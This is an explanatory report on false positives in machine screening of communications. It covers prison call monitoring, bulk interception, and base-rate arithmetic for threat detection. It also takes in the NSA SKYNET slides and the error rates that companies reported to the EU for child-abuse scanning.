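# False Positives in AI Surveillance of Communications, and Automatic Action on Flagged Signals

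## How communications are screened by machine

Automated screening of communications uses software to pick out the few phone calls, messages and traffic records that may concern a crime, an attack or some other danger. Intelligence agencies screen international internet traffic, police and immigration agencies search phone records, and prisons scan inmates' calls. Platforms look for illegal images and threats, and in Europe some of them scan private messages. Schools monitor pupils' accounts, and AI companies screen what people type to chatbots. They use software because of the volume. In one quarter of 2025, the Washington State prison phone system carried 2,572,043 calls averaging 15 minutes each (Washington State Department of Corrections, 2025). Listening to all of them would have kept more than 1,200 people busy full time, and there were also three million emails.

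Screening software produces flags, which mark messages, accounts, people or traffic patterns as suspicious. A flag on something innocent is a false positive.

### One call from a county jail

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a man in the Suffolk County jail in New York told his father in a phone call that the jail was covering up an outbreak, and talked about contacting the media. Verus, a call-scanning system from the California company LEO Technologies, flagged the call. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski describe the episode in *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*, drawing on the county's documents. It illustrates most of the stages of machine screening.

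The first stage is collection. The county told inmates that it monitored their calls, and it scanned as many as 600,000 minutes a month. A recording captures both speakers, so the father's words went into the system along with his son's.

Software then scores each item by how suspicious it appears. Verus used Amazon's speech-to-text service and a list of keywords, so its score was crude, showing only whether a listed word occurred in the call. Other systems compute a finer score, say from 0 to 1, and someone has to set the threshold above which the system raises a flag. With a word list, the choice of words determines which calls are flagged. In the spring of 2020 the list included "cough" and "infection", and Verus flagged thousands of calls on such words. The Intercept (2020) described a LEO brochure in which one sample call was flagged only for what the person outside the prison had said.

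A person should examine each flag before anyone acts on it, a step called human review. In Suffolk County, the action taken was to send an official report about the call to nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees. Other systems lead to more severe measures, such as a closed account or an arrest. Preventive action is a measure taken to stop harm before any harm has been established.

In the last stage, correction, somebody discovers that the action was wrong and undoes it. There is no sign of that in this case. The Prison and Jail Innovation Lab's *The New Panopticon* says it is unknown how the report affected the prisoner, and adds that people in custody who complain about conditions regularly risk retaliation. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski that people such a system links to gangs often cannot find out that they are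 on a list or how to get off it.

An error rate means little until someone has defined what the system is supposed to find. The flag on the Suffolk call was a false positive for a system meant to find threats, since the man had described no crime and threatened nobody, but it was correct for a jail that wants to know who is talking to the press. Jails have used Verus for purposes other than finding threats. In Calhoun County, Alabama, the authorities searched for calls in which prisoners vouched for the jail's cleanliness, hoping to use them to defend against lawsuits.

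Keyword matching is crude, but it can find what the police are looking for. LEO Technologies, the vendor of Verus, describes a case involving a missing college student and a tip about a truck. Investigators added the word "truck" to the alert list, and the next day Verus flagged a call in which an inmate talked about her disappearance. Evidence from that call helped police pick up a suspect and locate her remains. The vendor chose this story to sell its product, but it shows why an investigator would accept a keyword that must also turn up in many innocent conversations.

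### Mass and targeted surveillance, content and metadata

In targeted surveillance, the police choose a suspect and listen to that person's line, whereas in mass surveillance the operator of a channel takes in everyone's communications and searches them for suspects. The jail scanned its phones in this second way. Intelligence agencies do the same on a far larger scale, which lawyers call bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages: the agency intercepts and stores communications, applies search terms to them, has analysts examine the matches, and keeps, uses or shares the result.

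The court in that case held that privacy rights apply from the first stage and that the intrusion grows with each stage, though it did not regard interception followed by immediate discarding as particularly serious. The British government had argued that the only meaningful interference with privacy came when the system selected a communication for examination. On that view, people lose nothing when a machine collects and discards their messages, and false positives only become a problem at selection.

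An agency can use mass collection for a targeted search. If it already has a suspect's email address, it can search for that address in the traffic it has gathered in bulk, without accessing the suspect's devices.

Screening systems also differ in whether they examine content or metadata. Content is what people say, write or send. Metadata is data about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. The European Court of Human Rights pointed out that content may be encrypted or reveal nothing of note, while metadata in bulk allows an agency to map a person's social network, movements and habits. Metadata is also organised into fields, so a computer can sort it without interpreting language. Metadata is also sold. Cox (2026), in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records*, reported from an internal document that the US immigration enforcement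 agency was paying AT&T for "raw data and analytical services".

### Four ways of raising a flag

The oldest method uses selectors, such as keywords, phone numbers or addresses, to pick communications out of a stream. The European Court of Human Rights, drawing on a 2015 parliamentary report, described two systems of this kind run by the British agency GCHQ. One compared traffic on a small share of internet channels with identifiers of known targets, such as email addresses, and automatically discarded whatever did not match. Analysts then sorted the matches and opened only a very small proportion. The other system covered fewer channels and did not need a known target. It used a set of rules to discard the material least likely to be of value, then searched the rest with complex queries. Analysts could examine only the material that the queries had placed on an index.

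How often a selector flags the wrong messages depends on how specific it is. An email address belongs to one account, though several people may use it. Words are less specific because anyone can use them, and they can have more than one meaning. Suffolk County officials searched for "mara", which can mean a gang or a group of friends.

Hash matching applies to files, above all to images of child sexual abuse. Software reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal files, so it finds only files that someone has already identified. The result is either a match or no match. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so many services use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike. Someone must then set a threshold for how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and two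 unrelated pictures can occasionally meet it. A perfect match can also be a false positive if someone put an innocent file on the list.

To find new material, operators use a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a message, picture or account record is to belong to a category such as "threat". Developers train it on many examples that people have labelled, and it learns which features tend to go with which label. It also learns any mistakes or prejudices in the labels. The classifier has no information about the sender beyond what its input contains, so a joke and a threat in the same words get the same score.

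Anomaly detection needs no examples of the threat. The system learns or assumes what is normal, then measures how far current activity departs from it, usually using metadata such as the number of calls from a line or the amount of data leaving a network. This can reveal a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. But a flag shows only that the activity is unusual. A phone line that suddenly goes from five calls a day to fifty may belong to a drug dealer or to someone planning a funeral.

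Real products combine these methods. A selector may gather the calls that a classifier then ranks, and an anomaly in the metadata may prompt a look at the content.

### What language models change

Before large language models, software could search every communication but interpret very little of it, and the people who could understand calls had time for only a few. GTL, one of the two main US prison phone companies, carried over 4 billion minutes of calls in 2020 and argued that analysts could not listen to them all or read every transcript. It instead searched the audio for sounds resembling particular words. This method finds more mentions of a word but does not distinguish between its meanings.

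A language model takes the whole transcript and a written instruction about what to look for, and can return a score, a summary or a reason for concern. It can use the rest of the conversation to interpret "mara", since talk of a debt and a knife suggests a more threatening meaning than talk of a barbecue. It can also detect a threat that contains no suspicious words, and it is cheap enough to run on every call.

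The best-known deployment is at Securus, GTL's main competitor. *MIT Technology Review* reported in December 2025 that the company had trained a model on recorded prison calls and was using it to look for planned crimes. Its president, Kevin Elder, told the magazine that the model could search a "treasure trove" of data to detect when crimes "are being thought about or contemplated". According to Prison Phone Justice, a campaign site, human agents receive the flags and decide whether to act. The site also reports that Bianca Tylek of the prison rights group Worth Rises objects that prisoners get nothing for the use of their data, even though they pay for the calls that supply it.

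Elder's aim of catching crimes "much earlier in the cycle" makes errors harder to count. If staff step in and no crime follows, the record looks the same whether they prevented a crime or none was going to happen.

Other prison systems are buying similar tools. Call monitoring began as an optional extra on prison phone service, but the large phone companies have since made it a default part of the package, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025). The US Federal Bureau of Prisons chose Verus in 2026, under a five-year contract worth more than $106 million. It had asked for software that could transcribe, translate and analyse communications across its 120 institutions, with risk-based scoring, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* (2026). Verus still starts from an Amazon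 transcript, but it has moved beyond word lists and now uses generative AI to find context, coded language and possible threats, according to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*.

Slang is one example of the change. The ABA Journal's *Prisons and jails use artificial intelligence to monitor inmate phone calls* reports that LEO used to send investigators to its client prisons to add local phrases to the database. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon exploring AI to monitor military inmates’ phone calls* (2026) reports that the US military prison complex at Fort Leavenworth, which has about 650 inmates, now wants software that can identify new slang for drugs or crimes on its own.

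People disagree about whether all this reduces false positives. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, accepts that keyword flags strip words of their context, but S.T.O.P. (2026) argues that adding AI does not fix the problem and could produce false accusations at scale. One reason the group gives is that transcription is prone to errors, especially with Black and Latino speakers. That point holds however good the language model is, if it has only a faulty transcript to work from. The claim that AI cannot supply missing context is weaker, since these models do that better than a word list. But a reviewer can check whether a caller said "truck" more easily than whether the word was code for something, because judging that takes interpretation and the model's fluent explanation may be wrong.

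### Counting the errors

LEO reports that Verus has processed more than 4.2 billion minutes of calls. That figure measures volume. To judge how well a system works, one needs to sort its results into four groups. In an invented example, software screens 10,000 calls, 100 of which really concern an offence.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real threat or offence | 80 | 20 | 100 |
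| Innocent | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The 198 innocent calls that the software flagged are false positives, and the 20 real threats or offences it missed are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all screened items that are real threats or offences, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those real threats or offences that the software flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

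The other two measures are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that get flagged, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. So a vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2% for a system whose flags are wrong 71% of the time. Precision is the figure that matters to the person flagged and to the officer deciding what to do about it.

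Lowering the threshold normally moves calls from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the system misses fewer offences but flags more innocent people.

Suffolk County's figures show how little information outsiders usually have for judging these systems. Verus monitored more than 2.5 million calls there between April 2019 and May 2020, and the county counted 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls, according to Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski. Calculating the system's precision would require the number of calls flagged and the number of those flags that proved right, while calculating its recall would require knowing what the software missed. The undersheriff, Kevin Catalina, said the system had prevented suicides and solved violent crimes. The published figures are consistent with both his account and that of the system's critics.

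## Why most flags are false when threats are rare

In the invented example of 10,000 calls, one call in a hundred concerned an offence, and 71% of the flags were still false. Threats are usually much rarer than that. Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how probable something is given new evidence, shows how precision changes as threats become rarer. Here, it gives the probability that a flagged message is a real threat.

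### Ten billion messages a day

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Software that screens N messages meets bN real threats and flags rbN of them. It also meets (1 − b)N innocent messages and flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a system screens 10 billion messages a day, of which 100 are real threats, so the base rate is 1 in 100 million. Its recall is 99%, so it flags 99 of the threats each day. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10 million innocent messages. Roughly one in 101,000 flagged messages is a real threat.

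In this example, a threat is 990 times as likely as an innocent message to be flagged (99% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a message is a threat by 990. But those odds start at about 1 to 100 million, so after the flag they are still only about 1 to 101,000. It is a mistake, called the base rate fallacy, to ignore the starting odds and conclude that a flagged message is almost certainly a threat because the software is right 99.9% of the time.

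Better recall would hardly help, since catching the hundredth threat adds one true flag to 10 million false ones. The false positive rate has to fall instead. For half the flags to be true, the software can raise only 99 false flags a day, which is a rate of 99 in 10 billion, or about 1 in 100 million. That is about 100,000 times lower than the rate in the example.

| False positive rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
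|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 99 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the software classifies correctly, is a useless measure here. Software that never flagged anything would correctly classify all but 100 of the 10 billion messages, an accuracy of 99.999999%.

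The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software. In Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, computer scientist Ed Felten imagined a million intercepted messages, ten of them criminal, and the same false positive rate of 0.1%. That gives 1,000 false flags and a precision of about 1%. Precision is 1,000 times higher than in the 10-billion example because criminal messages are 1,000 times more common. An agency can therefore improve its precision without changing the software, by screening a smaller group in which threats are more common. One reader of Felten's post suggested searching for the name of an explosive in calls from Chicago's hotels instead of in every call in the United States.

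The same formula works for people. Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, applied it to the US National Security Agency (NSA) in an analysis that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced. Rudmin assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million US residents, a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, which gives a precision of 1.3%. Raising recall to 70% increased precision only to 2.3%. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%, precision reached 23%.

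Rudmin concluded that the agency's surveillance was useless for finding terrorists, because he thought precision should be close to 100%. His rates were all assumptions, and the last of them, which gives a precision of 23%, does not support his conclusion. At that precision, the list would contain 900 terrorists and 3,000 innocent people. It would be extremely valuable to investigators deciding whom to look into, but a disastrous basis for arrests.

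### The threshold trade-off

A classifier gives most innocent messages low scores and most threats high ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. Raising the threshold within that overlap flags fewer innocent messages but misses more threats, and lowering it does the reverse. Felten compares the threshold to a control knob. An operator can always turn it far enough to eliminate false positives, though the system may then flag nothing.

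The right threshold for flagging depends on the harm each kind of error does. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) contrasts credit card checks, where a false alarm is acceptable but a missed fraud is a problem, with spam filters, which may let some spam through but must not block wanted mail. Designers of a search for terrorists will mainly want to avoid misses, so the search will catch innocent people. Somebody then has to narrow down the results, because a list of 200,000 suspected terrorists is useless when nearly all of them must be innocent.

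Acting on a flag makes sense when the chance that it is true, multiplied by the harm of ignoring a real threat, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm of acting against someone innocent. With one true flag in 101,000, acting on every flag makes sense only if missing a threat is more than 100,000 times as bad as acting wrongly once. That could be true if the threat is a bombing and the action is a few seconds of further checking by a computer, but it is much harder to defend if the action is closing an account or sending the police.

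*Packet2Vec* (2020) tested a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on computer network traffic. At one setting the classifier found 98.8% of the malicious traffic, but about 94% of what it flagged was innocent. *Packet2Vec* also warns that ROC curves look too optimistic when one class is much rarer than the other. An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and neither depends on the base rate, so a classifier can have an excellent curve but very poor precision when threats are rare.

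Heise's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* applies the argument to scanning private messages for images of child abuse. Investigators cannot check thousands of reports a day, so operators must keep false positives low, which lets more offenders escape. Any given classifier has this trade-off, but a better one separates the scores more cleanly and can reduce both false positives and missed offenders.

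### Adding a second filter

The usual reply to these figures is that a second filter, such as another classifier or a person, can check each flag before anyone acts on it.

Suppose the second filter has the same error rates as the first and makes its errors independently, so it is no more likely to flag an innocent message that the first filter flagged than any other innocent message. It then also flags 0.1% of the 10 million innocent messages flagged by the first, leaving 10,000 false flags. A third independent filter would leave 10. True flags fall only from 99 to 98 and then to 97. Under these assumptions, precision reaches about 91%, even though almost all the flags from any one filter alone would be false.

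The result depends on the two filters making independent errors. If the second filter repeats half of the first filter's false flags, about 5 million remain, and precision rises only from 0.001% to 0.002%. Even if every filter of this type would repeat only the same 1% of the original false flags, 100,000 would remain however many such filters the operator added.

The two filters' false positives are likely to overlap. The innocent messages that reach the second filter already resemble threats, which is why the first one flagged them. One reader of Felten's post gave the example "Tonight is the night", which could refer to sex, a bombing, painting a room or a boat ride. Two classifiers that receive only those words face the same ambiguity, and if developers trained both on the same labelled examples, both will have learned the same mistakes. Another reader pointed out that outsiders cannot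 check whether the stages of a secret system are independent. Adding filters also cannot catch threats that the first one missed, because those never reach the second.

A second filter helps most when it has information that the first one lacked. Stephen Purpura, also commenting on Felten's post, described drug smuggling across the US-Mexico border. A scout car typically crosses 15 to 30 minutes before the car carrying the drugs, and someone in it may then phone back to say whether the way is clear. The call's location and timing, together with the criminal record of the car's owner, would reveal more than the words spoken, which could be ordinary.

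A human reviewer can add information in the same way, as far as time allows. But the political scientist Vera Wilde, whose work Heise describes, argues that mass screening for rare problems also fails when checking the results is costly or risky, or when no test can establish the truth. A reviewer can easily verify an image that matches a known illegal one, but may have no way to verify whether someone intends to commit a crime next month, in which case a second filter only adds another unverified judgment.

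### Many weak signals about one person

Combining many weak signals does not always produce a strong one either, as the mathematician Marco Pollanen shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). One suspicious contact may be a coincidence, and although fifteen seem unlikely to be, that intuition can be wrong.

In his example, a system monitors 1,000 attributes of each person, such as having visited a place on a list of suspicious locations, and flags everyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes named in advance is 0.005 to the power of 15, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, which is effectively zero. But the system flags a match on any 15, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes out of 1,000.

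An innocent person matches 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 attributes on average. The actual number varies from person to person and closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of at least 15 matches is therefore

P(X ≥ 15) = 1 − Σ e⁻⁵ 5ʲ / j!, summed from j = 0 to 14, ≈ 0.000226

That comes to about 226 false alerts per million innocent people. If a city of a million people had ten real targets and the system found them all, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

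More data can produce far more false alerts. If the agency doubles the number of attributes to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, an innocent person matches 10 on average, and the same formula gives about 83,000 false alerts per million, about 370 times as many as before.

The example assumes that everyone is innocent, that each attribute either matches or doesn't, and that every attribute has the same small probability of matching. Pollanen shows that letting these probabilities differ changes little. The most important assumptions are that matches are independent, both between people and between one person's attributes, and that the threshold stays fixed.

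Independence is unrealistic, because someone who visits one shop in a street is likely to visit its neighbours. Such links leave the average number of matches unchanged but make very high counts more common, so they generally add false alerts. In one of Pollanen's illustrations, 10,000 location cells in a city provide only about as much information as 64 independent ones. He calls his treatment of this effect heuristic, and he had no data from a working surveillance system. His one test on data about individuals, using 15 attributes from a census dataset of 30,162 people, found a modest effect. At a threshold of five matches, 13.8% of people were flagged, compared with a Poisson prediction of 10.0%. At eight matches, the share flagged was slightly below the prediction.

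In the model, false alerts can also fall very unequally on different groups. Pollanen imagines two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 people who have done nothing wrong, and a system that flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. The authorities watch one neighbourhood more closely, so its residents have a 2% chance of matching each attribute, against 0.5% in the other. The closely watched neighbourhood gets about 32,300 false alerts and the other about 1,400, so a fourfold difference in the chance of matching each attribute produces a 23-fold difference in false alerts.

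Pollanen's own formula does not support his conclusion that, beyond a critical scale, neither adjusting the threshold nor refining the algorithm can prevent failure. With 2,000 attributes, raising the threshold from 15 to 24 cuts false alerts from 83,000 to about 120 per million people, fewer than the smaller system produced. Doubling the threshold to 30, in proportion to the data, cuts them to about one per four million people. Pollanen objects that if the threshold grows with the data, the monitored population would have to grow impossibly fast. But his theorem describes growth in the largest population the system can screen before a false alert becomes likely, which helps the operator.

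Elsewhere he accepts that adjustable thresholds could extend a system's useful life, but he doubts that very high ones would still detect much. This objection is more serious, and whether it holds depends on what the new attributes measure. Suppose a real target matches 20 of the original 1,000 attributes on average, with the same kind of random variation. At a threshold of 15, recall is about 90%. If the 1,000 new attributes are unrelated to the threat, the target gains an average of only five matches by chance, and recall at a threshold of 24 is about 61%. If the new attributes are as informative as the old ones, the target matches 40 on average, and recall at that threshold exceeds 99%. Adding data can therefore improve a screening system if the data is relevant, but irrelevant data harms it even after the operator adjusts the threshold.

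### SKYNET

The NSA's SKYNET program tried to find a handful of people in the phone records of a whole country. It is known from internal 2012 slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The slides describe an experiment that predates large language models, and they do not show what the agency does today.

The analysts were looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders. According to The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), which reproduces one set of slides, they had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers and wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly". They used only metadata to score about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan.

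Eighty numbers, called features, summarised each phone owner's movements, contacts and daily habits. A second slide set from The Intercept lists behaviour that interested the agency: regular trips between certain cities, overnight stays, visits to airports, receiving calls but making none, swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off. None of these is a crime, and many innocent people do several of them.

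The analysts first averaged the features of the known couriers and looked for phones close to that average. When they set the threshold to miss half the couriers, this method wrongly flagged 20% of other phones. They then tried a random forest, which builds a set of decision trees, each from a different random part of the data. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the phone visited more than a certain number of cell towers.

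To test the random forest, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers and checked whether it could pick out the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed all belonged to innocent people. They repeated this for each courier. The false positive rate was 0.18%, again with half the couriers missed. They then took phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and added those with "interesting" travel patterns to the training data, which reduced the rate to 0.008%.

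Across 55 million phones, even these low rates would produce many false positives, about 99,000 at 0.18% and 4,400 at 0.008%. The number of couriers is unknown. If there were 100 and the system found half of them, about 0.05% of flagged phones would belong to couriers at the higher rate, and about 1% at the lower.

The rates are also uncertain. Missing half of seven couriers means finding three or four, and the 95% confidence interval for finding four out of seven runs from roughly 18% to 90%. The false positive rate of 0.008% is eight phones out of 100,000. Finding or missing one more courier could have changed the threshold, and therefore the false positive rate.

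### What the critics said, and the replies

In February 2016 an Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup used these figures to make a much more serious charge. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the article as saying that US drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, that the government had classified most of them as extremists, and that they may have been innocent. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told Ars Technica that the NSA's method was "ridiculously optimistic". Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objections that there were very few known terrorists to learn from and that a test is worthless if it uses the same records as the training.

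The charge about testing is only partly fair. The analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing on that courier, but the slides do not make clear whether they also used separate random phones for training and testing. Ball was more measured in comments to SC Magazine. He called random forests a good algorithm, but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The agency had already identified all seven couriers, and they may well differ from those it had failed to find.

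The link to the drone deaths is much weaker. Even the lower estimate of 4,400 false positives exceeds the number of people killed, so the government cannot have been attacking everyone the model would flag. The count of deaths also begins eight years before the slides, and the results in them were labelled preliminary. Hans Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, summarised a Guardian article that replied to the charge. According to the article, the method was an ordinary way to sift a large dataset, it produced leads for tracking an organisation, and the program was still an experiment. Gerwitz added that blaming the algorithm suggests better software would solve the problem, when people and institutions make the decision to kill.

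Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets alone, and more likely that analysts and commanders used its output as one of several sources, as with metadata in Afghanistan. A slide in the second set mentions a "human in the loop" who evaluates travel reports and sets priorities. But the article warns that doubt can enter at every stage of this process, and that commanders may trust a sophisticated tool too much. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) accuses the agency of the base rate fallacy, but concedes that the slides may show only a fragment of the story.

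Nobody outside the government can establish how the agency used the scores, and it declined to answer detailed questions from The Intercept about the people SKYNET identified. Its former director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which makes it reasonable to worry that the scores led to killings but does not connect the program to any particular death. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that the agency had tested the model on too few couriers to know how well it worked.

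In the best-known result, the highest score among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore went to one that the analysts thought probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and reported on the Taliban for years, and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) noted that the pattern appeared to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources. The model was designed to find people who travelled and used phones like couriers, as a journalist covering al-Qaeda would.

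Zaidan already had a number in a US terrorism database when the analysts made the slide. SKYNET had therefore not discovered a new suspect, and its agreement with the database proved little. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015) argues that a model improves only if someone corrects its wrong matches. When a strike kills an unidentified man and officials count him as a militant, the model gets no correction.

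### Using a list that is mostly false

The analysts judged SKYNET partly by counting how many of the highest-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring, a measure separate from the false positive rate. The table in the copy hosted by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, shows six such phones in the top 100, which is 46 times better than the average of 0.13 expected from a random choice. Matching earlier suspicions is an imperfect test, as Zaidan's case shows, and the other 94 phones may have belonged to innocent people. Still, an analyst with time to examine 100 phones would do better with this list than with a random one.

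Felten's first reply to the base-rate argument is that listening to ten innocent conversations can be justified if the eleventh allows the police to stop a serious crime, provided that a known and well-intentioned process chooses the conversations and the number of innocent ones does not grow too large. One true flag in eleven is a precision of 9%, which in the 10-billion example requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 10 million. The original example, with 101,000 flags for each real threat, falls far short of his standard. His argument is also about listening, and arresting ten innocent people would harm them much more than the loss of privacy from having their calls overheard.

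Felten also argues that operators can learn the error rate from experience by counting how many messages the system flags and how many of those turn out to be innocent. A judge who issues a warrant can require them to stop if too many are innocent. A reader suggested a version in which the police listen to the highest-scoring calls first and must move to a stricter threshold once half of the calls they have heard prove innocent.

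Matt Austern, another reader, objected that this measures only which messages still look suspicious after someone has examined them. A reviewer who believes the system is accurate tends to find evidence that a flagged person is guilty. The recorded error rate is then low, which strengthens the reviewer's belief. To avoid this, the person checking a sample of messages should not know which ones the system flagged, or should have some reason to look for its mistakes.

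Finally, Felten pointed out that operators can always reduce false positives by adjusting the threshold, so the useful question is whether any setting keeps them acceptably low and still catches some criminals. He guessed that no such setting existed with the speech recognition of his day, but he expected that this could change. To find out, he proposed that the government run a classifier over a large number of real messages without recording them and count the flags at each setting. It could then run the same classifier on messages it already knew to be criminal and count how many the classifier caught.

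A classifier's false positive rate is much easier to measure than its recall. When threats are very rare, almost every flag is false, so the total number of flags is a good estimate of the number of false positives, and nobody has to read the flagged messages. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1 in 100 million, a classifier would have to process about 300 million innocent messages without a single flag. A service that carries 10 billion messages a day would have enough within an hour. Measuring recall requires a large and varied collection of real threats, whereas the NSA had examples of only seven couriers.

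## Measured errors in the scanning of private messages

Few operators of screening systems publish how often their flags are wrong. But the EU rules that let companies voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse also require them to report each year what the scanning found and how much of that was mistaken. The rules lapsed in April 2026, and the EU restored them on 31 July until April 2028, according to the IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images.

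Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a French social app for young people, reported for 2023 and 2024. Their figures appear in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The companies ignored the Commission's standard form, which they said had arrived too late, and calculated their error rates in different ways. None gave a separate rate for each technology it used. That is a serious gap, because software that matches known pictures, software that recognises new ones and software that looks for grooming in text make different mistakes. (Grooming is an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes.)

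### Known images

Companies find copies of known abuse pictures by hash matching, most often with PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft that is more than 15 years old.

Abuse material is very rare among the things people send. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, roughly 1 in 370,000. LinkedIn scanned more than 24 million images and videos from the EU and identified one.

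At the 0.1% false positive rate used in the earlier example of 10 billion messages, Microsoft's software would have raised 9.6 million false flags. Even if all 26,000 items had been innocent, the actual rate would have been below 3 in a million, unless reviewers had first discarded many flags that the published figures omit. Hash matching can achieve such a low rate because an innocent picture is flagged only if it resembles a particular picture on the list. A family photo of a child in the bath may look like abuse to a classifier, but it is very unlikely to match the hash of another picture.

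Microsoft told the Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate. It had reversed its first decision in cases involving 34 items, but outsiders cannot calculate a rate from that figure because nobody outside the company knows how many decisions it rechecked.

Google's figures are the most useful for known images. In 2024, its hash matching flagged 1,834 items, and reviewers did not confirm 10 of them (0.54%). In 2023, they did not confirm 18 of 1,576 (1.14%). Precision was about 99% in both years. The improvement may be partly luck, since the difference is only eight items. Google did not disclose how many items it scanned, so its false positive rate is unknown.

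The Commission also quotes a far smaller number for PhotoDNA, a false positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion. The figure comes from 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the tool. The Commission does not explain what the 50 billion are. They appear to be comparisons between two unrelated pictures, in which case the risk for each scanned picture grows with the number of hashes it is checked against. With a list of a million hashes, an innocent picture would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching something. Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would then produce about 190,000 chance matches, seven times the number of items it identified. So either the true rate is well below the quoted ceiling or reviewers discard many matches. If the 50 billion are scanned pictures instead, Microsoft would get one chance match about every five years.

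On either reading, the figure covers only accidental resemblance. It leaves out innocent files that someone put on the list by mistake and pictures that two reviewers would disagree about.

### New images

Companies can find an abuse image that is not on a list of known images only through a classifier or a user's complaint. Demand for classifiers is growing because generative AI can produce new abuse images at will. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for companies' reports, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023.

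Google and Yubo told the Commission they used classifiers for new material. In 2023 Google had people review every possible new image before reporting it, but its published error rate covers only hash matching. Yubo's rate covers new images and grooming together. The Commission's report therefore contains no measured error rate for new images alone.

Thorn, a US organisation that builds detection tools, claims that operators can set its classifier to a precision of 99%. The Commission equates this with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the second number does not follow from the first. By the formula for precision, both can be true only if at least 9% of the pictures in the test showed abuse. Of Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, 26,000 (0.00027%) were identified as abuse. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% that scanned those items and caught all 26,000 would also raise 9.6 million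 false flags, so its precision would be about 0.3%.

In February 2026 Birgit Sippel, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed limiting scanning to "known, hashed" material, according to Agence Europe's *MEP Birgit Sippel proposing to extend derogation from ePrivacy Directive*. This would have ruled out classifiers, the technology with the least certain error rate. Scanning would also have missed any picture not yet on a list, including pictures of children whose abuse is still going on.

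### Grooming in text

Software that looks for grooming rates a conversation on a series of characteristics and combines the ratings into a probability. Conversations above the company's threshold go to human reviewers. The Commission says these tools detect patterns but cannot deduce what the conversation is about. This seems to conflict with one of its own examples, a product from the company Hive that it describes as able to interpret full sentences and linguistic subtleties.

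Yubo is the only company that reported an error rate for this kind of detection. Its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged in 2024, and on 20% in 2023. The Commission calls the 2024 result an "accuracy" of 87%, but this is the precision, since it counts only flagged cases. The report is also inconsistent about what the figure covers, defining the calculation in terms of grooming flags but adding new images in a note beside it.

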